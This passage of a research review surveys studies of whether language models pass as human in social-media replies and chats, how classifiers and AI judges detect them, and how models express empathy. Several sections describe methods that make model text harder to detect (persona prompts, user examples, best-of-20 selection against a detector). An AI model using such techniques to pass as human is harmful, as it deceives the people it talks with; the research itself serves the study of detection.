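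The toxicity score was among the most useful features for distinguishing nearly every model from people on all three platforms, though a random forest's reliance on a feature does not show which group had more of it. Hashtags and emojis helped identify models on X, while the number and length of words mattered more on Bluesky and Reddit. In the Empath comparison, positive emotion, affection and optimism separated models from people on several platforms, and politics, aggression and power also did so on Reddit.

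Reddit had the most categories with a significant difference and Bluesky the fewest, which Pagan and colleagues relate to the norms of each platform. Sample size may explain part of this pattern, since a difference of the same size is more likely to reach significance in a larger sample. They had 9,840 human replies from Reddit, 5,000 from X and 1,180 from Bluesky. The instructions could also have contributed to the length differences, since the models had to write exactly one sentence while people could write as they liked.

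### Which adjustments helped

The researchers then started with a bare request for a concise reply and added one element to the prompt at a time. Adding the description of the user made almost no difference, and with some models the replies became slightly easier to detect. Adding ten of the user's own replies as examples lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Adding the user's earlier posts on related subjects, which a search program retrieved for each message, lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.

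The last addition was fine-tuning the models on the users' replies. This helped many of the instruction-tuned models but made some base models considerably easier to detect, so examples and retrieved posts were the only additions that helped consistently. They show the model how a person writes and what that person has said before. Given only a description such as "sarcastic and interested in economics", the model has to infer how the person writes.

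The best combination for each model typically lowered BERT's accuracy by about 10 points compared with the standard prompt. Having the model write 20 replies to each post and using a second classifier to pick the one most likely to pass as human lowered it by another 5 to 10 points. After both changes, BERT still identified 70 to 80 per cent of the replies correctly.

The prompt improvements changed some of the features that distinguished models from people. On X, 15 to 20 Empath categories had commonly separated the two, but afterward only seven did, and only for three of the nine models. Positive emotion was still a distinguishing feature on X and Bluesky, as was negative emotion on Reddit, but affection and optimism mostly were not. Average word length became the most important feature in the random forest. Toxicity rose in the importance ranking on X and Reddit, but the ranking is relative,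 so a feature can rise simply because the hashtags and emojis above it no longer help to tell models from people.

Pagan and colleagues' data support the claim that emotional language was among the hardest things to correct, which is slightly weaker than their conclusion that it is the clearest remaining sign of a machine. On X, six models no longer differed from people in any emotional or topical category, yet BERT could still detect their replies well above chance. It must have detected them by something other than the frequency of emotion words.

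### Sounding human and saying what the person said

The changes that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar to what the user had written. Between the standard prompt and the best combination, median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. On Bluesky it fell from 0.34 to either 0.28 or 0.26 (the paper gives both figures).

The researchers then used the sets of 20 candidate replies to pursue each goal separately. In one version they kept the candidate most likely to pass as human, and in the other the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply. The median similarities were as follows.

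| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best combination, most human-sounding of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best combination, closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Replies selected as closest in meaning to the human ones were not reliably harder to detect than unselected replies. Pagan and colleagues take this as evidence that human-sounding style and accurate content are inherently competing goals.

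Sounding human and getting the content right probably don't conflict that strongly. The two selection methods chose the same reply 5 to 10 per cent of the time, and random choices from 20 candidates would match 5 per cent of the time. If human-sounding replies tended to have the wrong content, the methods should have agreed less often than chance. Selecting for a human sound also reduced similarity little, if at all, beyond what the improved prompts had already lost. The two qualities look largely independent, so improving one shouldn't improve the other.

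The third row of the table also needs careful reading because the researchers had to know what the user had really written to pick the reply closest in meaning. Someone using a model to predict a person would not know this. The best of 20 attempts will also beat a typical attempt on almost any measure. The row does show that the models could produce a closer reply but had no way to identify it.

It is also unclear how high a perfect imitation would score. If a user answered a post about bus fares with a joke about cycling, a complaint about the council would score low, even if the same user might have written it on another day. The study does not measure how similar two replies to the same post by the same person would be. Without that measurement, a median of 0.2 or 0.3 is useful for comparing methods but not for judging how far any of them falls short of a perfect imitation.

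### Small models and single replies

These results come from a narrow test. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and did no better than smaller related models, so Pagan and colleagues infer that size alone does not make a model sound more human. But one large model from 2024 is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. All the text was from social media, and the Reddit part was entirely political, so hostility may have mattered more than it would in a chat between friends.

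The biggest limitation for the study of conversation is that each item was a single sentence. The models lacked the full discussion that the human author could see, and they never had to respond to an answer.

### Language models as judges of chat

*Inverse Turing Bench* (June 2026), by William Hager and colleagues, tests detection on 557 pairs of real transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each pair contains the same interrogator's two chats, one with a human witness and one with a machine. A judge reads both and must say which witness is human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9 per cent. The original interrogators were right in 54.6 per cent of these pairs.

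The averages don't show the large difference between machines with a persona prompt and those without one. Based on the published percentages, 271 pairs had a persona and 286 did not.

| Judge | No persona | Persona | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% | 76% |
| Original human interrogators | 69% | 40% | 55% |

When the machine used a persona, Opus was right in 160 of 271 pairs, or 59 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 53 to 65 per cent), which is only slightly better than guessing. The result of 78 per cent therefore mixes easy and hard cases, and it would have been lower if more of the machines had used a persona.

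GPTZero, a commercial detector, did best of all, with 89.4 per cent when it read only the witness's messages. Detectors of this kind exploit the way a model produces text. Because a model usually picks tokens it considers probable, its writing tends to be less surprising to another model than a person's writing is. The average surprise of a message with n tokens is

−(1/n) × [log P(w₁ | c) + log P(w₂ | c, w₁) + …]

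and a low value suggests a machine. GPTZero did about equally well whether or not the witness had a persona. Perhaps a model told to use slang still uses the slang that is most predictable. The weakness of the method showed up with ELIZA, whose stock phrases are not the output of a language model. GPTZero picked the human over ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 were right every time.

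These results help explain why persona prompts strongly affected human judges but had little effect on Pagan and colleagues' classifier. The prompts differed, since one prescribed a casual style and the other described a particular user. But the benchmark shows the same split with a single prompt, which misled people and language models far more than it misled a statistical detector.

Hager and colleagues also tested whether vocabulary alone distinguished the witnesses. A classifier that used only the frequency of each word scored 47 per cent, which is no better than guessing. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that takes word order and context into account, reached 78 per cent after training on the other transcripts. In these short chats, the traces seem to lie more in how the words are put together than in which words appear.

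More capable judges usually scored higher. GPT-5.4 scored 68 per cent with a high reasoning setting, while GPT-4 scored 48 per cent. But letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason at length lowered its score from 63 to 58 per cent. No judge scored consistently higher on longer dialogues.

The scores may overstate how well the judges can detect a machine. The best judges were newer than the models they were judging, so their training data may have included the kind of writing those models produce. Many interrogators were also trying to expose the machine, and their questions would have drawn out more evidence than an unsuspecting person's small talk.

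### Seven chatbots that caught almost no machines

*When machines judge humanness*, by contrast, describes an experiment in which seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each questioned one hidden participant at a time. They could ask up to ten questions of their own choosing before estimating how likely the participant was to be human. In 238 tests, they identified an AI participant as an AI only three times. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives the figure as three out of 98 tests, which suggests that the other 140 had a human participant.

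Part of the explanation is that the chatbots saw one participant at a time, so any bias against answering "AI" would make them miss machines. Such a bias has no effect in the benchmark's pairs. Di Maio and colleagues saw the same tendency in their group chats, where AI examiners used the label "human" too often and were only 46.9 per cent accurate.

Reluctance cannot be the whole explanation, however. The seven chatbots gave AI participants an average probability of 0.88 of being human, compared with 0.78 for real people. If they had compared the participants in pairs, they would probably have picked the AI as the human more often than not. The chatbots therefore detected some difference between the two groups but took it as evidence for the wrong answer.

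Older models do this in other tests too. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPT-3.5 chose the human conversation only 40 per cent of the time, too far below half to be explained by chance. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read transcripts of earlier Turing tests and did worse than chance. The seven chatbots date from around the first half of 2025, about a year before the best judges in the benchmark. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 judge written answers, GPT-5 did far better. Improvement between generations could explain much of the contrast.

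The chatbots' questions may have made matters worse. They asked most often about emotions and feelings (14 per cent), memory (13 per cent) and behaviour (11 per cent), though human interrogators had found questions about human experience among the least useful. To explain their verdicts, the chatbots most often cited how authentic the participant's personality seemed (26 per cent) and how genuine the emotions seemed (25 per cent). A judge that takes articulate feeling as a sign of humanity will prefer a machine that describes emotions well to a person who gives very short answers.

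Some of the AI participants also had detailed instructions, and a persona was enough to bring Opus down to 59 per cent. To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to show the same judges the same participants both one at a time and in pairs.

### Why people miss what a classifier finds

People are poor at telling bots from humans in many settings. In an experiment described in the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, people discussed politics with each other and with AI bots on a social network for four days at a time. They knew that bots were present, but they were wrong 58 per cent of the time about which accounts were bots.

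In the large comparison by Zhang and colleagues, people who read chats correctly recognised 66 per cent of the human contributions but only 47 per cent of the machine ones, according to a Russian news report on the study (Antipov, 2026, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*). Fairly simple classifiers trained on the same material did considerably better than people on most of the six tasks.

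One reason is that a classifier can add up many small differences. Suppose human and machine texts differ in 20 independent features, each by a quarter of a standard deviation. A classifier using only one feature would be right 55 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. The combined difference grows with the square root of the number of features, so for all 20 it is 0.25 × √20, or about 1.1 standard deviations. A classifier that weighs all 20 correctly would be right 71 per cent of the time. Real features overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice. But a reader cannot track average word length, comma counts and word variety across a chat, or know how much weight to give each.

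A classifier also trains on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, but most people never learn whether the stranger they were chatting with was a machine. A mistaken belief about what typing errors or slang indicate can therefore last indefinitely.

People's one advantage is that they can ask questions. Antipov reports that judges in a small follow-up chatted live with a person and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and identified them correctly in all ten conversations. The model's stock refusals and the speed and length of its messages gave it away. The judges began to make mistakes when the researchers switched to a Llama model without safety restrictions, so much of what they had noticed was specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

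### From many texts to one chat

A detection rate describes a large collection of texts, so it can mislead when applied to a single conversation. An accuracy of 75 per cent might mean that every reply contains a faint sign of its author, or that half the replies contain an unmistakable one and judges can only guess about the rest. Differences in emotional vocabulary are also averages. Models may use more optimistic words than people do, but many people are optimistic, so one cheerful message is weak evidence that a model wrote it.

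More text from the same source usually makes it easier to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a classifier judges 75 per cent of single replies correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 21 replies from one account will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The real gain is smaller because errors about one author are not independent. A person who writes like a machine in one reply will probably do so in the next.

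Human readers also distinguish real conversations from generated ones more accurately when they see longer extracts. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, a 2025 study, people read transcripts of recorded phone calls and of calls written by models. With short snippets, they judged 44 per cent of the real calls and 38 per cent of the generated ones to be human. With long excerpts, the figures were 64 and 29 per cent. Readers misjudged the openings of real calls especially often, attributing 35 of 49 to a bot. These models were not set up to deceive anyone, though, and *Inverse Turing Bench* found no clear effect of length, which suggests that a good persona can remain convincing over a few more messages.

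The chance that a flagged reply really came from a machine depends as much on how common machine replies are as on the program's accuracy. Suppose a program correctly identifies 75 per cent of both human and machine replies, and one reply in ten comes from a machine. Out of 1,000 replies, it will flag 75 of the 100 machine replies and 225 of the 900 human ones, so three-quarters of the replies it flags will be human.

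Better detectors exist for ordinary prose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four and found that one, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to at most 5 in 1,000 human texts without missing much machine writing. In the example above, that limit would mean four or five false alarms instead of 225. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram remained largely accurate, while the results of the other three, including GPTZero, varied with the kind of text.

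Machine-written text is harder to detect in chat than in prose because the messages are short, colloquial and dependent on what the other person has just said. GPTZero's 89 per cent accuracy in the benchmark came from comparing two conversations, exactly one of which had a human witness. When it classified each witness's messages separately, it was right 77 per cent of the time. Someone who wonders whether a stranger online is a machine has only one conversation to judge, and at that rate even this detector would be wrong in nearly one case out of four.

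## Recognising emotion and answering with empathy

A conversation partner answering someone who is upset has to write fluently, work out from the text what that person feels, and reply as a person plausibly might. Language models do very well on tests of recognising emotion. Readers also tend to like their sympathetic replies, often more than replies from people, but this is poor evidence that the replies resemble human ones.

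### Emotional-intelligence tests

Psychologists test emotional intelligence with short stories and multiple-choice questions that have right and wrong answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in the winter of 2024–25. The human scores for comparison came from the designers' original trials of the tests.

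| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a person in a longer story feels | 85% | 67% |
| What someone in an upsetting situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| What you would think after a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| What you would do about a colleague's emotion | 75% | 45% |

In one question of the first kind, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses between joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. In one of the third kind, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly. He can see his friends after work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. The correct answers come from experts or psychological theories, so a high score means a model gives the answers psychologists would recommend.

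The models may have been trained on some of the questions, since the full lists for three of the tests are online. But they also led by 30 points on the test about setbacks at work, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests. When 467 people each took one of the original tests and ChatGPT-4's version of it, they averaged 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new ones. The averages were close partly because differences in difficulty cancelled out. On one test people scored 93 per cent on the new version and 69 per cent on the original, while on another they scored 47 per cent on the new version and 68 per cent on the original. The model could invent believable emotional situations, but it was much worse at judging how hard people would find them.

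The size of the models' lead depends on which people they are compared with. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) also used the test about which emotion a situation causes. It compared eleven models with psychology students in Sydney, who averaged 71 per cent. GPT-4o scored 80 per cent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (71) did about as well as the students, and the smallest models did far worse.

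A higher score does not always mean a better simulation of human conversation. The test about setbacks at work asks what you would think, for example, if your boss complained about neglected projects just after you had finished an important one. The test-taker picks two of four thoughts. Two are helpful, such as remembering the client's praise, and two are harmful, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. Picking at random would score 50 per cent on average, so people's 56 per cent is barely above chance. Many people probably know that brooding doesn't help and admit that they would do it anyway. A model that picks the helpful thoughts 86 per cent of the time can identify them, but an employee simulated that way would be unusually level-headed.

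### Cognitive and affective empathy

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks and feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Williams and Rosman conclude that large models have more cognitive empathy than people and much less affective empathy. The claim about cognitive empathy rests partly on the test just described and partly on stories about misunderstandings, white lies, bluffs and persuasion. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got full marks on the stories, but the human scores came from children, and the best-scoring group was eight years old.

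The evidence on affective empathy comes from the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate how often they have certain reactions, such as getting excited when someone else is excited. Williams and Rosman told the models to answer as if they were rating their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5, while psychology undergraduates average about 44.

Those low scores are hard to interpret. A person who fills in the questionnaire summarises memories of how they reacted to other people. A model has no such memories, so it writes an answer that suits the character it is playing. If that character is an AI assistant that says it has no feelings, the score will be low. The same model would probably score high if told to play a soft-hearted nurse, though its ability to feel would not have changed.

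The questionnaire's scoring raises another problem. Respondents rate sixteen statements from 0 for "never" to 4 for "always". Eight of the statements describe indifference to others and are scored in reverse, so "never" earns 4 points. Someone who answered "never" to everything, as a machine without feelings might, would score 8 × 4 = 32. All eleven models scored far below that, and five scored 0. To get 0 from actual answers, a respondent would have to claim to be always indifferent and never moved. The models may have answered that way, or the scoring may have counted refusals as zeros, but in either case the score would not measure a lack of feelings.

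The contrast between high cognitive and low affective empathy therefore comes from two different kinds of test, one in which the models solved problems and one in which they described themselves. It reasonably summarises how assistants answer these tests, but it is weak evidence about how a model expresses emotion in a conversation.

### Emotion representations inside models

Researchers can also look for emotion in a model's internal activity, which doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. While the model processed a story, they recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token.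 For each emotion e they then calculated

v(e) = average activation over stories about e − average over all the emotions

They also removed patterns that appear in unemotional text. The resulting direction in activation space is called an emotion vector. The further the activations at a token extend in that direction, the more active the emotion concept is there.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test a user says they feel great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the message was just as cheerful. The arrangement of the vectors also resembles the way people rate emotions. The main dimension along which they vary correlates with how pleasant an emotion is (r = 0.81), and the second with how intense it is (r = 0.66).

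The model has one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's, and it uses both sets for any pair of characters. It therefore has the information it needs to make one speaker respond to the other's feelings. Activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just before the reply begins, predicted the emotion of the reply (r = 0.87) better than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The "loving" vector rose at this marker in all eight conversations tested, whether the user had lost a job, was complaining about a useless answer or had just learned that honey never spoils. Eight conversations is a small sample, but the result suggests that the assistant prepares a caring tone almost regardless of what the user feels.

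Sofroniew and colleagues did not find a lasting emotional state. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A classifier trained to detect a character's underlying mood did well on conversations like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion. The model can still use earlier text to infer how a character feels, which matters for how emotion changes over a whole conversation.

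Adding an emotion vector to the model's activations, a method called steering, shifts the output towards that emotion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, found a similar arrangement by pleasantness and intensity in two smaller models, in both English and Chinese, and could steer their tone. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour at every model size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

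Steering works better for some emotions than others. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which texts had been steered agreed that the tone had moved towards joy or anger as intended. The joyful texts stayed fluent, but the angry ones collapsed into garbled swearing. This may be a side effect of the method rather than an inability to write anger, since a prompt can produce coherent angry text.

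Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any subjective experience. The patterns show that a model's emotional language depends on fairly general concepts of emotion, but not that the model expresses an emotion when a person would or as strongly.

### The parts of a sympathetic reply

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that make models' sympathetic replies popular. They defined ten tactics that readers can identify in the text, labelled each phrase of a reply with at most one tactic, and compared the resulting sequences.

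Suppose the tenant whose landlord has sold the flat posts about it on a support forum. The invented reply below uses seven of the ten tactics, in an order typical of a model.

| Words of the reply | Tactic |
|---|---|
| I'm so sorry to hear this. | Emotional expression (X): the writer's own reaction |
| Having to find a new home in six weeks sounds overwhelming, | Paraphrasing (P): restating her situation or feelings |
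| and it makes complete sense that you feel sick about it. | Validation (V): treating the feeling as normal |
| You're stronger than you realise. | Empowerment (E): praising her ability to cope |
| It might help to ask the new owner for more time, | Advice (A): something she could do |
| as buyers are sometimes willing to keep a tenant. | Information (I): a fact or resource |
| This could even turn out to be a fresh start. | Reappraisal (R): a different way to see the situation |
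| Try to look at just one or two listings a day, | Advice (A) |
| and remember that it's okay to feel anxious. | Validation (V) |
| A local tenants' group may also be worth calling. | Advice (A) |

The other three tactics are self-disclosure, questioning and offering assistance. A friend might use only these: "God, the same thing happened to me in March. Did he tell you in writing? I've got a car if you need to move boxes."

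The first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues used 101 Reddit posts. Twenty-seven people with a psychology degree or similar training wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered every post. The researchers told the people to write as a close friend of the poster and the models to write as a peer supporter. The second study used 1,000 posts, three newer models, and the most popular user comment of at least 100 words under each post. Human annotators labelled the tactics in the first study, and a language model labelled them in the second.

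The people and models used about the same number of different tactics per reply, but the models repeated the same ones from reply to reply. In the first study, all three models paraphrased and validated in at least 90 per cent of their replies and gave advice in at least 89 per cent. None of the models' replies contained self-disclosure, compared with 17 per cent of the psychology graduates' replies and 68 per cent of the Reddit comments. Questions appeared in at most 11 per cent of the models' replies.

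### How fixed the template is

The researchers then searched for a single sequence that would fit as many of the models' replies as possible. In the notation programmers use for text patterns, it is

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

A question mark means the item is optional. A plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. The invented reply above, XPVEAIRAVA, fits the template from beginning to end. A reply also counts as a match if it ends early but fits the template up to that point, or if it continues after the template is complete. The table shows how many replies fit the opening (the first four items) and how many fit the whole template.

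| Writers | Opening | Whole template |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| People with psychology training | 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% |
| *Second study* | | |
| Reddit users | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% |

The second study is the fairer test because the researchers had built the template to fit the replies in the first. The models' match rates fell to between 60 and 83 per cent but stayed far above people's. In the replies that matched, the template accounted for 81 to 92 per cent of the models' tactics.

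However, the template is looser than it looks. After the opening, it alternates between two groups of tactics, [AIP] and [VXER], which together contain seven of the ten. Any sequence of those seven can be split into alternating runs of the two groups, so their order does not matter once a reply has opened correctly. After that, a reply can fail to match only if it discloses something, asks a question or offers help before the template is complete.

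The high match rates thus mainly reflect how models open a reply and what they leave out. Models start by restating the problem or calling the feeling understandable, and they seldom ask, offer or disclose anything. Most Reddit comments fail to match at the opening, including any that start with "I went through this too". Models and people do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't show that models follow a fixed order from the first sentence to the last.

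Pooling the human replies also makes people look more varied. A model is in some ways a single writer, but the 1,000 Reddit comments came from many people, each of whom might have habits as regular as a model's. Comparing replies by the same person would show how much of the variety comes from differences between people. Pooling cannot fully explain the result, however, because six models from three companies shared nearly the same habits, and six unrelated people probably would not.

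The instructions may also have contributed. The models were asked for an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words, while the Reddit users were not asked for empathy. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test persona prompts, and they note that models may avoid self-disclosure by design, since it would be false for a model to say it had lost its flat. That reason does not apply when a model is playing a person.

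### Closeness and self-disclosure

When a model plays a person, it may disclose more than people do. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. The students answered eight questions and read their partner's answer after each one. Some got small-talk questions, and others got "deep talk" questions, such as what their most treasured memory is or what they value in a friendship. Afterwards they rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each showing more overlap than the last.

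The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, although the students thought the exchange was live. The program added random delays to suggest that somebody was typing. Three men and three women wrote the human answers in a laboratory. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the others in February 2024, from a one-sentence prompt to invent six students and answer as each of them. No partner responded to anything a participant wrote, so the study could test how people react to personal statements but not turn-by-turn responsiveness.

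In the first study, the researchers told every participant that their partner was human. After deep talk, participants felt closer to the AI characters (4.48 on average) than to the real people (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to the real people (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The kind of talk clearly affected how the AI compared with people (p = 0.005), but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

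Kleinert and colleagues propose that the AI characters created more closeness because they disclosed more about themselves. They measured self-disclosure with a program that counts words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI characters scored 38.0, compared with 32.3 for the people. Participants also felt closer to partners who scored higher (r = 0.24, about 6 per cent of the variation in closeness).

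This correlation suggests that self-disclosure made participants feel closer, but it could appear even if self-disclosure had no effect. The AI characters scored higher on self-disclosure and also made participants feel closer, so any other difference between them and the human partners, such as more polished or warmer answers, could produce the same pattern. The comparison of self-disclosure also rests on only twelve partners. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary how much the same writer discloses.

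The human partners also had more reason to be careful. They were writing for a stranger in the same room, who would receive their answers after the session, and they had been told to answer within 90 seconds. The model was playing an invented student, who could share a painful memory without risking embarrassment. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that this lack of risk gives AI an advantage. If they are right, participants liked the model's answers because they were more open than those a real student would give a stranger.

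### The effect of source labels

People react differently to a message depending on whether they believe a human or an AI wrote it. Researchers can test this by keeping the text the same and changing only the source label, which is what readers are told, truthfully or not, about who wrote it. Any difference in the ratings then comes from what readers believe. Gueorguieva and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people found a reply less empathic when told that an AI had written it.

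In their second study, Kleinert and colleagues gave the deep-talk answers to new participants and told them the partner was an AI, which was false for about half. These participants' average closeness was 3.72, compared with 4.17 for those told their partner was human. They also wrote shorter answers, 182 words in total compared with 198. Their closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange, so believing that the partner was an AI weakened the bond but did not prevent it.

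The title of their paper adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the evidence for this part of the claim is thin. If the AI's advantage depended on the label, its lead over the human partners should have differed clearly between the two labels. The difference was not significant (p = 0.155), so the AI may have kept some of its lead even when participants knew it was an AI.

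In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) showed 307 people ten answers from a possible partner's online dating profile. A language model had written all the answers, but some participants were told that the partner was human and others that it was an AI. Romantic interest and closeness did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both depended instead on how good and how human-like participants found the answers.

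The two results are compatible. The label effect in Kleinert and colleagues' study was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the true effect in the dating study were that size, and half of the 307 people saw each label, the study would have had about a 40% chance of missing it. The tasks also differed, since people in the dating study read a profile and did not think they were taking part in an exchange. The label may matter more when people believe a partner is reading their answers.

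Labels saying whether a person or an AI wrote a reply can change how people rate it, so a study of emotional realism has to hide the source or vary the label separately from the text. Otherwise a low score may reflect dislike of AI, and a poor imitation may score higher because it is falsely labelled as human. Someone could also use a false label to deceive people.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

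Many people feel more sympathy than they put into words. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people each hold three four-minute text conversations in which they comforted a language model playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. Other language models scored how well each person encouraged the partner to say more, acknowledged the partner's feelings and showed understanding. They deducted points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the partner's feelings.

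People's ratings of their own general empathy explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their scores. After the conversations, 87 per cent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model judges rated only 9 per cent as having done so effectively. Kumar and colleagues call this the silent empathy effect. About 22 per cent of people's messages were of the kinds that lost points.

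The gap would look smaller with a more lenient judge. People broadly agreed with the models about which conversations were better, choosing the higher-scored of two 73 per cent of the time when the scores were 5 points apart and 93 per cent when they were 10 apart. But this agreement does not establish how much understanding is enough. The people doing the comforting also knew that their partner was an AI in a role-play, and they might have tried harder with a friend.

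In the study, the template's opening also appeared in 12.5 per cent of people's conversations, almost the same share as in the Reddit comments. The researchers also had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, do the comforting. They measured how different each message was from the most similar one by another supporter, on a scale where 0 means the two have the same meaning. People's messages averaged about 0.44 and the models' between 0.18 and 0.20, so newer models' messages are still much more alike than people's.

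The most skilful people also wrote messages that were more alike than other people's, with an average similarity of 0.35 to 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth. Some similarity therefore seems to come with skill, perhaps because there are only so many good ways to acknowledge a feeling. But the models' messages were far more alike than even this group's, so skill explains only part of the difference.

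### Why a preferred reply may be unrealistic

Readers' preference for AI replies is well established. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, 500 raters who did not know who wrote each reply rated the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, and people's replies at 3.71. Two earlier reviews they cite found the same pattern, one in all 19 comparisons and the other in 13 of 15 studies.

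The preference is moderate in size. In the first study the average difference, d, was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the chance that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one is

Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Readers would therefore find the human reply more empathic about four times in ten.

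A consistent preference for either model or human replies in such ratings means that the two differ, though some people take the ratings as a sign that models have become emotionally human-like. If a model's replies matched human replies in kind and frequency, readers who did not know the source would on average rate them the same. Here they differ partly because people often give unwanted advice, talk about themselves or fail to express sympathy, while the models reliably restate the problem and say that the feeling makes sense. Similarly, in the deep-talk experiment, the AI characters that created more closeness were also more open than the real students.

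The right standard for a model depends on the role it is playing. A simulated counsellor should sound like a counsellor rather than an average person, and replies by psychology graduates fitted the template much more often than Reddit comments did. The models' default style of sympathy is closer to a trained helper's than to a friend's or a forum stranger's, but even the trained writers fitted the whole template less than half as often as the models did.

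To measure realism, researchers would have to ask which reply a person wrote, rather than which is more empathic, and compare the model with people in the same role. They would also need to examine the spread of replies as well as the average. A model that was always moderately kind could match the average rating, but real replies to the same bad news range from an offer of a spare room to a change of subject. The tenant's friend, who answered "omg no. have you looked at anything yet?", did not paraphrase or validate anything. Raters would probably score that reply low for empathy, though it is an ordinary thing for a friend to write.

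## Politeness, cooperation and conflict in simulated speech

A model comforting someone is expected to be kind, but models also have to play people with less reason to be kind, such as customers, patients and colleagues in a meeting. Companies test customer-service assistants on simulated customers because hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, and trainee clinicians practise on simulated patients. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues note in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) that researchers also simulate whole discussions, for instance to test a social media platform or forecast how people will respond to a new policy.

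These roles bring out behaviour that a short Turing test rarely does. In most of Jones and Bergen's games, the interrogator made small talk, and neither party needed anything from the other. A customer seeking a refund, by contrast, needs the assistant's help, and the assistant may misunderstand, ask for an order number the customer can't find, or refuse. The customer may then answer in one word, repeat themselves, lose their temper or leave. A realistic simulation would do these things about as often as people do.

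### How simulated customers write

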